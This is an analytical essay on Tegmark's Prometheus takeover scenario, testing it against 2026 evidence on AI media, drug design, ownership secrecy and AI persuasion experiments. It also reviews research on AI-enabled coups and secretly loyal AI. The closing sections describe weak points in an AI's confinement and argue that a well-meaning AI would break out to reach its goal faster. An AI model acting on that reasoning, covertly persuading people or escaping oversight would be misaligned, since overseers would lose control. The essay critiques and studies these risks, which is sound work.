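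Most titles do much worse. About 490,000 micro-dramas came out in China in the first nine months of 2026, more than 90% of them made with AI, according to People's Daily's *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). Huang Qiang, a vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech, counted about 2,450 hits among them, or 0.5%. He also said that with the best video models, Kunlun had never turned more than 20% of its batches of 100 AI-generated clips into a good drama. He blamed the way people organized the work, not the models, and argued that choosing the right image still takes human taste. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus' skill at predicting reviews is supposed to supply that taste.

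Outside China, AI-made dramas had a smaller market. Huang Lanlan's article cites a forecast by the research firm DataEye of $650 million for 2026, up from about $100 million in 2025. The 2026 figure would come to about $1.8 million a day for all producers together, less than a fifth of the Omegas' daily earnings after one month.

The closest real counterparts to the Omegas' website are VibeShort and StoryReel, two apps that specialize in AI-made dramas. Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026) reports that both started in the first half of 2026 and were among the top 15 overseas short-drama apps by revenue for the first nine months of the year. A new company can therefore find a paying audience for AI-made series within months, as the Omegas do. But executives at YouTube and at the parent company of the drama platform ReelShort told Yicai Global that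 viewers abroad were still reluctant to accept AI-made shows, and some YouTube users complained about them.

Feature films had done badly. *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, the first AI-generated feature in Chinese cinemas, opened in October 2026. It cost $1.5 million, not far above what the Omegas spend on computing for their first film. It made about $180,000 on its opening weekend from more than 10,000 screenings, or less than $18 per screening. *China's First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (Lang, 2026) reports that it had made $253,000 after 11 days, and that the most optimistic forecast for its whole run was $460,000. Ticket sales did not cover the cost of the AI computing, according to TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office* (2026).

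In the United States, *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in one Los Angeles theater on December 4, 2026. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called it the first major theatrical release of a fully AI feature. AI generated every image, but human actors performed all the voices, and the director, Zack London, said that about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). If all of them worked the full year, they put in nearly 100,000 hours. In Tegmark's story, Prometheus makes the Omegas' first film in a day without human guidance. The wide release of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is set for January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the film will make money.

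These results don't refute the episode, because Prometheus makes better films than Hollywood and the AI of 2026 did not. But they make the Omegas' lie about who made the shows look more useful than it did in 2017. The Omegas hide the AI so that nobody will guess how powerful it is. By 2026 an AI-made series would hardly have surprised anyone, but many viewers would have disliked it for being AI-made. Edward Saatchi, the producer of *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, told wary theater owners that the film was "human-made", with a human story and a human team, and presented it as animation.

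The biggest difference from the story is competition. China released about fifteen times as many micro-dramas in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, but the industry's revenue did not grow nearly as fast. *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* (Chen, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at over 100 billion yuan ($14.91 billion), and the forecast in People's Daily for 2026 was just over 120 billion. If producers kept up this pace through December, average revenue per new title would fall by more than 90%, from roughly $450,000 to under $30,000. This is a crude average, since older titles also earn money, but the direction is clear. When everyone can make shows cheaply, most of the savings go to viewers and to the platforms that control what people see. The Omegas keep the savings because, as on MTurk, nobody else has Prometheus, and this time they also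 own the platform.

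## Front companies, inventions and community jobs

The media company makes the Omegas rich, but most of the world economy depends on physical goods, which Prometheus cannot make itself. Robot factories would solve that problem, but the Omegas refuse to build any that Prometheus could control directly, because they fear a breakout. Instead, they use it as an oracle, a system that only answers questions, and hire people to build what it designs.

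### Research by proxy

In the Nautilus text, the Omegas recruit many first-rate scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports on new physical effects and manufacturing techniques. Prometheus writes the reports, but the staff at each site believe colleagues at the other sites wrote them. The staff test the ideas, learn how they work and build the next machine.

Tegmark writes that ordinary research is slow largely because of trial and error. Prometheus already knows the next steps, so progress depends on how quickly people can understand and build the right things. He compares Prometheus to a good teacher, whose students learn science much faster than they could discover it. Prometheus also predicts how long people will need for each step, and starts with tools that they can master quickly and then use to make more advanced ones. Within two years they are making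 far better computer hardware than anyone else. The Omegas keep this hardware secret and use it only to upgrade Prometheus.

The deception would be hard to keep up. A scientist who reads a surprising report wants to question its author. Prometheus could answer in writing under an invented name, but it is offline, so the Omegas would have to relay every message. If five thousand researchers each asked one question a week, the Omegas would receive a thousand questions every working day.

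Two years is also very little time to develop new computer hardware. Engineers usually need at least that long to build and equip a factory for advanced chips, and each batch then spends about three months in production. The Omegas could afford a factory, which costs $10 billion to $20 billion, or 100 to 200 days of the media company's later revenue. But even if they could buy an existing one right away, they would have time for only about eight batches in a row, which leaves Prometheus little room for mistakes. Its only source on physics is its copy of the web, which may contain nothing on how a new material behaves when an etching machine runs slightly too hot.

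The plan also weakens the confinement, because a chip with billions of transistors is no easier to check than the games the Omegas gave up. This matters less while the chips only run Prometheus in its offline room. The robots that the Omegas' companies sell are a bigger lapse. They gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transportation, retail, construction, mining and farming. Tegmark doesn't say who writes their software. If Prometheus does, the Omegas are taking the kind of program they thought too dangerous to put in a game and selling it in machines that can move physical objects.

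### The invention boom

Outsiders see startups in many countries announcing breakthroughs at about the same time. A South Korean company launches a laptop battery that stores twice the energy in half the mass and charges in under a minute. A Finnish firm sells a cheap solar panel twice as efficient as the best competitor, and a German one makes a wire that carries current without resistance at room temperature. A Boston company announces a Phase II trial, a mid-sized test on patients, of a weight-loss drug without side effects, and a California company starts one of a cancer drug that turns the immune system against cells with common cancerous mutations.

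No known law of physics forbids these inventions, but some are harder to make than they sound. If an ordinary laptop battery holds 50 watt-hours, the new one holds 100, and charging it in a minute takes 6,000 watts, over three times what an ordinary American wall socket supplies. The best solar panels on sale in 2017 turned a little over 20% of sunlight into electricity, so the Finnish panel has to exceed 40%. A cell with a single light-absorbing material can convert at most about 33% of normal sunlight. The firm would have to stack several materials, as makers of satellite panels already did, and keep the price low enough that people would buy the panels for their roofs.

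Tegmark is more cautious about the drugs. He leaves both in Phase II trials, though an Indian company is rumored to be selling something similar to the weight-loss drug on the black market.

### How fast AI-aided discoveries reach use

By 2026, AI had made the design stage much faster. Biohub, a research organization, used its model ESMFold2 to search for proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, and finished in days instead of months. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported similar work with general-purpose models.

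The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026) says that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to one of five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had reported a 19% success rate. Redesigning binding loops in six existing nanobodies, which are small antibodies, worked more often, with 128 of 182 new sequences binding.

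Failing nearly 90% of the time costs little here, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − (1 − 0.109)^n

This reaches 90% with 20 designs. The Omegas' engineers have a harder problem when one tool must work before they can build the next. If a process has ten such steps and Prometheus has a 90% chance of getting each one right the first time, all ten work on the first attempt only 35% of the time. After each failure, the engineers have to build again. Human understanding can be the main limit, as Tegmark says it is, only if Prometheus is right almost every time about things nobody has tried.

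A protein that binds to its target also needs much more development and testing before it can become a medicine. The best-known test case for these later steps is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company says it reaches a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual two and a half to four years (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that "you're moving with the speed of traffic" after that point.

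Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial, the large test that normally comes before approval. According to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, the company hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly eleven years after it found the target. If the design stage took 18 months, an AI that did it instantly would still leave more than nine years. In general, if AI can speed up only a fraction f of a project, the whole project can become at most

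1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. Here f is about 0.14, so even instant design would make the project only about 1.16 times as fast.

The last four years show which delays the Omegas could avoid. Insilico plans to spend about 26 months recruiting 320 patients, a year treating the last of them, a month on the results and three months on the application, and it allows six months for the regulator to decide. Money could shorten the recruitment. Insilico expects to use about 50 sites, or one new patient per site every four months. With 500 sites and enough willing patients, the Omegas could fill the trial in under three months. Money couldn't shorten the year of treatment, because the trial measures what happens to patients over 52 weeks. Prometheus might predict the result correctly, but a regulator who had never heard of Prometheus would have no reason to accept its prediction. Even a very rich company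 would probably need close to two years for this stage.

Prometheus could save more time by choosing the right drugs to test, which could spare the Omegas entire failed trials, though each remaining trial would take as long as before. Springer Nature Research Communities' *AI Meets IPF* notes several failures in late-stage trials for this disease over the past decade. Rentosertib's prospects rest on a 12-week trial with 71 patients, in which those who took 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 milliliters of lung capacity while the placebo group lost 20.3. The groups were small, and the results of the larger trial could still be disappointing.

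The Omegas could sell batteries and solar panels sooner than medicines, which need a drug regulator's approval. Buyers would still want evidence that a panel lasts 25 years, and engineers can only partly imitate aging with heat and damp. The boom is therefore believable for some products within a few years of a correct design, and least believable for medicine and new chips.

### Hiding the owner

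The Omegas control all these companies, but a team of lawyers hides this behind a series of intermediaries. In a typical arrangement of this kind, one shell company owns the startup and a second shell company in another country owns the first, so anyone who looks up the owner finds only another company. Proxies also file Prometheus' patents.

Some governments try to prevent this by requiring companies to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. The United States had no general federal rule of this kind when the book came out. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 introduced one, which supporters hoped would help uncover abuses such as money laundering, according to Leddy's *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*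 (2026) explains that in August 2026 the government permanently exempted American companies and said it would delete what Americans had already reported. Only certain foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report, and Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* notes that they can leave out American owners.

The firms in Boston and California would therefore have nothing to report. The Finnish and German firms would have more trouble, because the European Union has required its members to set up ownership registers since a 2015 directive, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). A court ruling later ended public access to the registers. Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* describes a newer directive that gives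 access to journalists, campaigners and academics whose work concerns money laundering and related crimes. Kyckr, a company that sells business data, reports in *Beneficial Ownership Registers in the EU* that 23 of the 27 members had made such access lawful, but that only 44.4% of the registers were open to these users in practice.

The Omegas could also divide their shares to stay off the registers. EU rules generally treat a person with a stake of about 25% or more as an owner, so five Omegas holding 20% each would fall below the threshold, unless the authorities could show that the Omegas controlled the company in some other way.

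The secret is more likely to come out through a leak. The scientists and data-center staff know nothing about Prometheus, but the lawyers must know that the companies belong together. In 2016 journalists used the Panama Papers, millions of files leaked from a single law firm that set up shell companies, to expose owners all over the world. Patents would give competitors another clue, because patent offices publish most applications after 18 months. Somebody could notice that dozens of seemingly unrelated young companies were all years ahead of their fields. Few of the companies are listed on a stock exchange, officially because shareholders would block their spending on community projects. Staying unlisted also spares them the disclosures that listed companies must make.

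### Community jobs and the 4%

The new companies fund community projects to win over the people they put out of work. Under slogans such as "Investing in our community", they spend a large part of their profits on hiring, often of workers who lost their jobs at disrupted competitors. Prometheus works out which jobs would most benefit the workers and their neighbors at the lowest cost. Where governments already provide good services, the jobs are often in culture, caregiving and community building. In poorer regions, the companies also run schools and clinics and build housing, parks and basic infrastructure. The Humanitarian Alliance later takes over much of the coordination.

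Tegmark gives a mathematical reason why this is affordable. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas could win their hearts and votes with a modest fraction of their profits. Let s be the poorest half's share of world income, g the raise they get as a fraction of their income, and p the Omegas' profits as a share of world income. The raise then takes up this fraction of the profits:

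s × g / p

Tegmark doesn't say how large the profits are. If they equal 20% of world income, doubling the income of the poorest half (g = 1) would cost 4% of world income, or a fifth of the profits. But profits that large would be more than half of all the profits, interest and rent in the world, which together come to roughly a third of world income.

The 4% figure for the poorest half's share of world income looks too low. World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* puts the share at 8% in 2025, up from 6% in 1980. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* puts the poorest half's share of the world's consumption spending at 12% in 2025. Households spend a little under 60% of world income, so this is about 7% of income, close to the Lab's figure. If the share is 8%, doubling the poorest half's income would take 40% of the Omegas' profits, which is no longer a modest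 fraction.

Tegmark's number may still be the better one for this purpose. The Lab adjusts incomes for the lower prices in poor countries. The Omegas earn dollars and would pay many of these workers in rupees or naira, so their cost depends on market exchange rates. At those rates the poorest half's share is well below 8%, which may be how Tegmark arrived at 4%.

In absolute terms the bill is enormous. By the Lab's figures, the poorest half is 2.8 billion adults with an average income of about $5,100 a year, or $14 trillion in all. If the media company gave them its entire annual revenue of $36.5 billion, each would get $13. Exchange rates might cut the bill by more than half, but films still couldn't pay for it. The Omegas can't be this generous until the front companies dominate much of world industry.

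They also have to replace the wages that their robots take away. Suppose the poorest half of the world, many of whom are farmers and laborers, lost half of its income. Using the Lab's figure of 8% for that group's share of world income, the Omegas would have to pay 4% of world income to restore what people had lost and another 8% to double their original income. The total of 12% would take 60% of the Omegas' profits if those profits equaled 20% of world income. Cheaper goods would make up for some of the lost wages, and a well-run clinic may be worth more to a village than it costs.

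The 4% is of little help in rich countries, because few voters there belong to the poorest half of humanity. Replacing the income of an American warehouse worker who used to earn $40,000 a year costs about eight times as much as doubling the income of an average adult in that poorest half. The Omegas can save money by spending where elections are close. Winning over local politicians is cheaper, and the Omegas do it by giving them generous donations and letting them take credit for the projects. This gives the officials best placed to ask who owns the companies a good reason not to.

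## News channels, courses and elections

While the front companies win over local communities, the Omegas also start news channels. In the Nautilus text, they add these channels all over the world within a year of the launch and pay for them with profits from entertainment. The channels are free, carry no advertising and lose money by design. The Omegas present them as a public service.

The Omegas can afford this. Hiring 50,000 journalists, roughly twenty times as many as Reuters employs, at a total cost of $150,000 each would cost $7.5 billion a year. That is about a fifth of the media company's annual revenue at the rate it reached after three months. Competitors lose viewers to channels that don't need to make a profit, and more and more of these competitors sell, usually to a consortium that later turns out to belong to the Omegas.

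### Trust first

For about two years the Omegas mainly try to earn trust. Their reporters cover local news thoroughly and expose real scandals. A web service pays anyone who sends in something newsworthy, which seems to explain why the channels are so often first with a story. Prometheus actually finds many of these stories by monitoring the internet in real time, and the channels credit them to citizen journalists.

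This is hard to reconcile with the confinement, because Prometheus has no internet connection. The Omegas would have to feed the web into its room through a link that carries data in only one direction. Some power plants use such links to send readings out without letting anything in. But the stories still have to leave the room as messages to the Omegas, who would need to pass on breaking news around the clock.

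In politically divided countries, the Omegas run a channel for each faction, each with a different official owner. Where possible, they use proxies to buy channels a faction already trusts, then remove the ads and gradually add their own material. Where the government censors the news, they comply at first. Their private motto is "The truth, nothing but the truth, but maybe not the whole truth." Prometheus tells them which politicians to present favorably, which corrupt local politicians they can expose, and whom to bribe.

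The plan's weak point is its staff. The Omegas hire some of the best investigative reporters in the world, who would wonder who is paying for free news in so many countries. An editor could refuse to run a story about the funding, but the reporter could still take it to one of the remaining competitors.

### Persuasion by news and courses

About two years after the launch, the Omegas start using the trust they have earned. Observers have already noticed a gentle push toward the political center. Channels for groups hostile to each other still criticize the other side, but mostly over concrete questions of money and power, with fewer rumors and personal attacks. Now these channels also run touching stories about people on the other side and investigate those who profit from the conflict. The entertainment shows include likable characters from rival nations, whom Tegmark compares to the sympathetic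 minority characters who helped the civil rights and gay rights movements.

The campaign against nuclear war uses more of the Omegas' empire. Blockbuster films show a war starting by accident, and documentaries explain what a nuclear winter would do to each country. Scientists who want fewer weapons get airtime to discuss new studies, and the organizations that fund the studies have received large donations from new tech companies. A viewer who finds the same concern in a film, a documentary and a scientific study would think that three independent sources agree, although the Omegas are behind all three. Nothing in the campaign has to be false, and many people share its aim.

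Prometheus also makes online courses. Given what a person knows, it can work out the fastest way for them to learn a new subject while staying interested, whether they are an illiterate 40-year-old or a biologist with a doctorate. Many of the courses are free, and teachers use them in class. Prometheus uses the same skill for political ends in what Tegmark calls "persuasion sequences". Each video changes the viewer's opinion a little and makes them want to watch another on a related topic, which is likely to persuade them further. To calm a conflict between two countries, for example, the Omegas release separate historical documentaries in each country that give a more nuanced account of how the conflict began.

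Fully personal courses would overwhelm the Omegas' safety checks. If ten million learners each received one ten-minute video a week made just for them, more than 40,000 people would have to work full time to watch the videos before release. The Omegas could instead make a limited set of versions of each course, such as 250 to cover 50 languages and five starting levels. These would be easier to check but less tailored to each learner, and so probably less persuasive.

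### The seven slogans

Support soon grows for a program with seven slogans. Political commentators notice the program but not its purpose, which is to weaken every existing center of power. Tegmark says that slogans two to six erode the power of the state. He doesn't explain how each one does so, but the likely mechanisms are easy to infer.

| Slogan | How it helps the Omegas |
|---|---|
| 1. Democracy | Voters choose more of the world's leaders, and the Omegas can influence voters |
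| 2. Tax cuts | Governments have less money to spend |
| 3. Government social service cuts | People depend less on the state and more on the companies' schools and clinics |
| 4. Military spending cuts | States have less force to use against the Omegas, and defense contractors lose business |
| 5. Free trade | Governments can't use tariffs to protect local firms from Omega companies |
| 6. Open borders | States lose control over who enters, and companies can move staff freely |
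| 7. Socially responsible companies | Companies take over services that governments used to provide |

Several of the slogans reinforce one another. Tax cuts force governments to cut services, which the Omegas' companies then provide. Voters see less reason to pay for the state, which makes the next tax cut easier. Other powerful groups weaken even though no slogan targets them. Established businesses can't compete with Prometheus, and political parties and religious groups have nothing like the Omegas' media.

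The opposition can't agree on what to oppose. The Omegas use the right's own slogans, but the tax cuts mostly help the new companies that are ruining the right's business supporters. Traditional industries all ask for bailouts and compete for limited public money. The left dislikes free trade and the service cuts but welcomes smaller armies and less poverty. Events also move too fast for anyone to organize a joint response.

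People whose pension funds own shares could cause more trouble than Tegmark allows. In the story, the global stock market keeps falling because the companies taking over the economy mostly aren't listed on it. A community job is little help to someone of 70 who has lost their savings this way. Rich countries have millions of people with such pensions, many of them near retirement, and older people tend to vote.

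### Elections and the Humanitarian Alliance

Parties running on the seven slogans win landslide victories in one country after another. They present themselves as centrist, calling the right greedy and the left hostile to innovation. Almost nobody knows that Prometheus picked the people the Omegas groomed as candidates.

The companies then set up the Humanitarian Alliance, officially to coordinate their community projects. It funds education, health and better government around the world, including in countries that the technology boom has largely missed. Before Prometheus, a movement for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) had been gaining support as an answer to job losses. The movement collapses because the Omegas' companies already in effect provide one. But the Alliance asks the people it supports to work for its cause, and many end up more loyal to it than to their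 own government.

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a similar future in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the candidate who offers voters the most material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

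Eventually the Alliance's budget dwarfs those of all governments combined, and it acts as a world government. This would require an enormous change in who spends the world's money. No company today earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP (Hadshar 2025, *Extreme power concentration*), while governments spend roughly a third of world income. If the Alliance spent 12% of world income, the rough cost of replacing lost wages and doubling the poorest half's income, its budget would be twice that of all governments together only if they cut their spending to 6%, less than a fifth of what they spend now. In many rich countries, state pensions alone cost more than 6% of national income. The Alliance would have to take over the pensions as well, or voters would have to accept losing them.

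Elections can't give the Omegas control of the whole world either. By Hadshar's figures, a little over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies and almost 6 billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Tegmark writes in a single sentence that "a few dictators and others" resist violently and refuse to be bought, and that all of them fall to carefully orchestrated coups or mass uprisings. This suggests that other rulers did accept bribes. The Omegas therefore have to rely heavily on bribery and force in countries with nearly three quarters of the world's people, including nuclear powers such as China and Russia. Yet most of the prelude's political plot is about persuading voters.

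### How well AI persuades people

The Omegas are right that AI can be better at persuasion than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants' answers with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

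The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did worse than the debaters, trailing the AI by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

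The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Groups of persuaders that made more factual claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones. The people they tried to persuade were also poor at telling when a partner was making things up. The Omegas could therefore persuade people with falsehoods, although they don't need to on their news channels.

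When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To win an election, an AI would therefore have to keep persuading people until they vote.

It also needs people to listen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the Omegas' hidden influence. They built a chatbot with the usual features, and after using it for four weeks, 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could bring the subject up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive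 conversation on the subject at the end.

The researchers then measured the share of people who supported a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument changed that share by about 1 percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero, while one open conversation changed it by 21 points. A more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, detected a small effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the effect from the open conversation.

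The covert chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered it. This rarity explains only part of its weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who did meet the argument, the effect was less than a fifth of that of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had suggested more openings met the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

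Neither result would easily produce a landslide. A shift of 1 point would turn a 50–50 vote into 51–49, which could decide a close election. To reach 60–40, the Omegas would need about 48% of voters to have an open conversation shortly before the election, assuming each conversation had the effect measured in the experiment. The researchers chose basic income as the subject because few Americans have firm views on it. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, so it would be much harder to persuade voters to support open borders.

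### Why a news channel might do better than a chatbot

The Omegas have some advantages that the covert chatbot lacked. People expect to hear about politics when they turn on the news. By contrast, less than 6% of Americans' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude touched on politics or social issues in one week of September 2026, according to figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A news channel can raise a subject every night without seeming strange. It can also leave out a story, and viewers who haven't heard of it elsewhere are unlikely to notice.

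In the story, the Omegas also own most of the news, including the channel for the opposing faction. A chatbot user can compare the chatbot's opinion with the newspapers, but a viewer who suspects an Omega channel of bias may switch to another one they own.

Television is weaker in other ways. A broadcast can't answer a viewer's objection, and the AI in the experiments was most persuasive when it could reply to one person with many facts. A sympathetic foreign character in a comedy is more like the chatbot's passing remarks about basic income than like those replies. The courses might reach many people and still work like a conversation, but only if they respond to each learner, which would also make them hard for the Omegas to check.

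There is little evidence yet that trust makes later persuasion more effective. In the chatbot experiment, the covert effect was larger among people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Those people had used it for only four weeks, whereas the Omegas spend two years earning trust. However, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks.

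Voters in the story have other reasons to support the Omegas. Their schools and clinics have improved, there is less war, and most people tell pollsters that life is getting better. These gains probably explain the landslides better than any sequence of videos does.

### A tyrant, a police state and a raid

In chapter 4, Tegmark asks what happens if the Omegas' CEO is a tyrant, or becomes one after gaining power. The CEO could start with surveillance. Tegmark recalls that the American spying Edward Snowden revealed aimed to record all electronic communication for possible later analysis. Prometheus could also understand all this communication. By reading every message, listening to every call and tracking phones and card payments, it would know roughly what everyone was doing and thinking.

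The next step is a "security bracelet" that everyone has to wear, supposedly to fight crime and help in medical emergencies. It uploads the wearer's location and conversations, and it can punish small offenses with electric shocks and inject a lethal toxin if someone tries to take it off. Human police might refuse an order to kill an entire group of people, but an automated system would carry it out. Tegmark thinks such a state would be almost impossible to overthrow.

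A CEO who didn't care about winning elections could skip the media campaign and have Prometheus design weapons. In one of Tegmark's examples, a disease spreads unnoticed, and the only cure is to wear the bracelet.

In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Gunitsky (2026) describes the problem that this automation is supposed to solve. Dictators need capable subordinates but can't trust them, since a general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup. They usually choose loyal people over able ones and govern badly as a result. AI could help them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them, though the title shows that Gunitsky doubts this will go smoothly. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

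Critics of such a regime may have AI too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes activists using it to organize and to hold governments to account. This would help less in Tegmark's story, where nobody else has an AI comparable to Prometheus. The best protection comes earlier, while Prometheus is confined and can act only through the people who handle its messages. The CEO chose those people for their idealism, and a tyrant would have to deceive the other Omegas, win them over or lock them out.

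In another variation, heavily armed agents storm the headquarters, arrest the Omegas for threatening national security and seize Prometheus for the government. They say they are federal agents but may work for a foreign government or a competitor. Tegmark uses the raid to argue that even a CEO with good intentions may not get to decide what happens to the technology. In the prelude, the CEO warns the Omegas that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to stop them or steal their code. Tegmark admits in chapter 4 that hiding such a large project from state surveillance would already be difficult.

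### Research on AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this kind of danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They note that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and that this spreads power through society. AI that does these people's jobs could remove this limit, and the paper describes three ways it might help a few people seize a country.

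One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. This danger is greatest in the military, where robots could replace soldiers who might have refused to fire on their fellow citizens. Tegmark's bracelet could replace police in the same way.

Another is AI with a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors, until armies and governments were using AI loyal to that one person. The Omegas do something similar with people when they groom candidates who owe their success to Prometheus. The robots their companies sell would be a more direct route if Prometheus writes the robots' software.

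The third is exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. On the first day Prometheus is exceptional only at programming AI, but within a week it gives the Omegas a detailed plan for building their business empire. The rest of their takeover depends on no one else having a comparable AI.

The researchers also wrote a short scenario in which the American government starts a program called Project Prometheus in 2030. Its director makes the country's military AI secretly loyal, and combat robots surround the White House. This takeover is much faster than the one in the prelude and relies on force. The paper notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, provided the rest of the army did not intervene.

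Several of the proposed defenses would not have stopped the Omegas. The researchers recommend audits to detect secret loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, and government oversight. All three require outsiders to know that the AI exists. The Omegas' employer is known for ordinary AI products, and most of its staff think the Omegas are dreamers who will always be decades from success.

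*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on how companies use AI internally, describes how a company could seize power unintentionally as governments come to depend on its AI for critical operations. The Omegas plan their takeover, but from the outside the rise of the Alliance would look much like this. When a ministry closes because the Alliance runs better hospitals, nobody has to decide that day whom to obey, as soldiers and judges do in a coup.

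Some researchers think a company would have trouble getting that far. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the government of the company's home country could notice the threat and block it. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The percentages are partly guesses, as nonplus says, but the reasoning behind them makes the raid more plausible than the prelude. The Omegas can avoid being blocked only by staying hidden for years while they build the largest business empire in the world.

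Military force is another obstacle. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. Steckler discusses an AI acting on its own, but human plotters would face the same armies. In democracies, the Omegas reduce this problem by first persuading voters to cut military spending, but a dictator who distrusts them has no reason to make such cuts.

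Someone can accept that a small group could seize power and still question whether preventing it should be a priority. One argument against working on the problem, listed by 80,000 Hours, is that concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI. A single group with no competitors could develop AI slowly and carefully, as the Omegas do when they give up games. But a group that most people oppose can't ask those people to help supervise its AI. It would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and an AI with other goals could use that opportunity to keep power for itself.

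## Prometheus breaks free

In the prelude, the Omegas keep Prometheus in its box for years, but in chapter 4 Tegmark argues that they would probably fail to contain it, because Prometheus would have a good reason to leave and the box has several obvious flaws.

### Why a helpful AI might leave

Tegmark argues that Prometheus would have a reason to break out even if it didn't hate its confinement. He writes that it might have something like human emotions, but that nobody should assume so. He supposes instead that the Omegas gave it the good goal of helping humanity flourish, by some reasonable criterion, as fast as possible. The Omegas are slow and reject anything that looks like a breakout risk, so Prometheus would reach its goal sooner if it got out and ran the project itself. Outsiders would also have less time to stop the plan.

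To illustrate Prometheus's situation, Tegmark asks the reader to imagine being locked in a cell by kindergartners after a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five. The children tell their prisoner to help humanity flourish, but won't let the prisoner out to show them how to plant food because they fear being overpowered. The prisoner could write instructions, but would first have to teach the children to read. Tegmark bets that anyone in this position would try to escape, even someone who wanted only the best for the children.

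Prometheus might not stay loyal to the people who gave it its goal, and Tegmark uses birth control to explain why. People evolved a sex drive because it helps genes spread. Many people understand this and use contraception anyway, because they care about sex and not about their genes. Prometheus could likewise know exactly why the Omegas gave it a goal and still care only about the goal.

### What the argument assumes about goals

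The kindergarten example is persuasive partly because the adult is obviously right about what the children need. Prometheus has only the Omegas' criterion for flourishing, which they may have written badly. If they did, only the Omegas, slow and fearful as they are, could correct the mistake before Prometheus acts on it.

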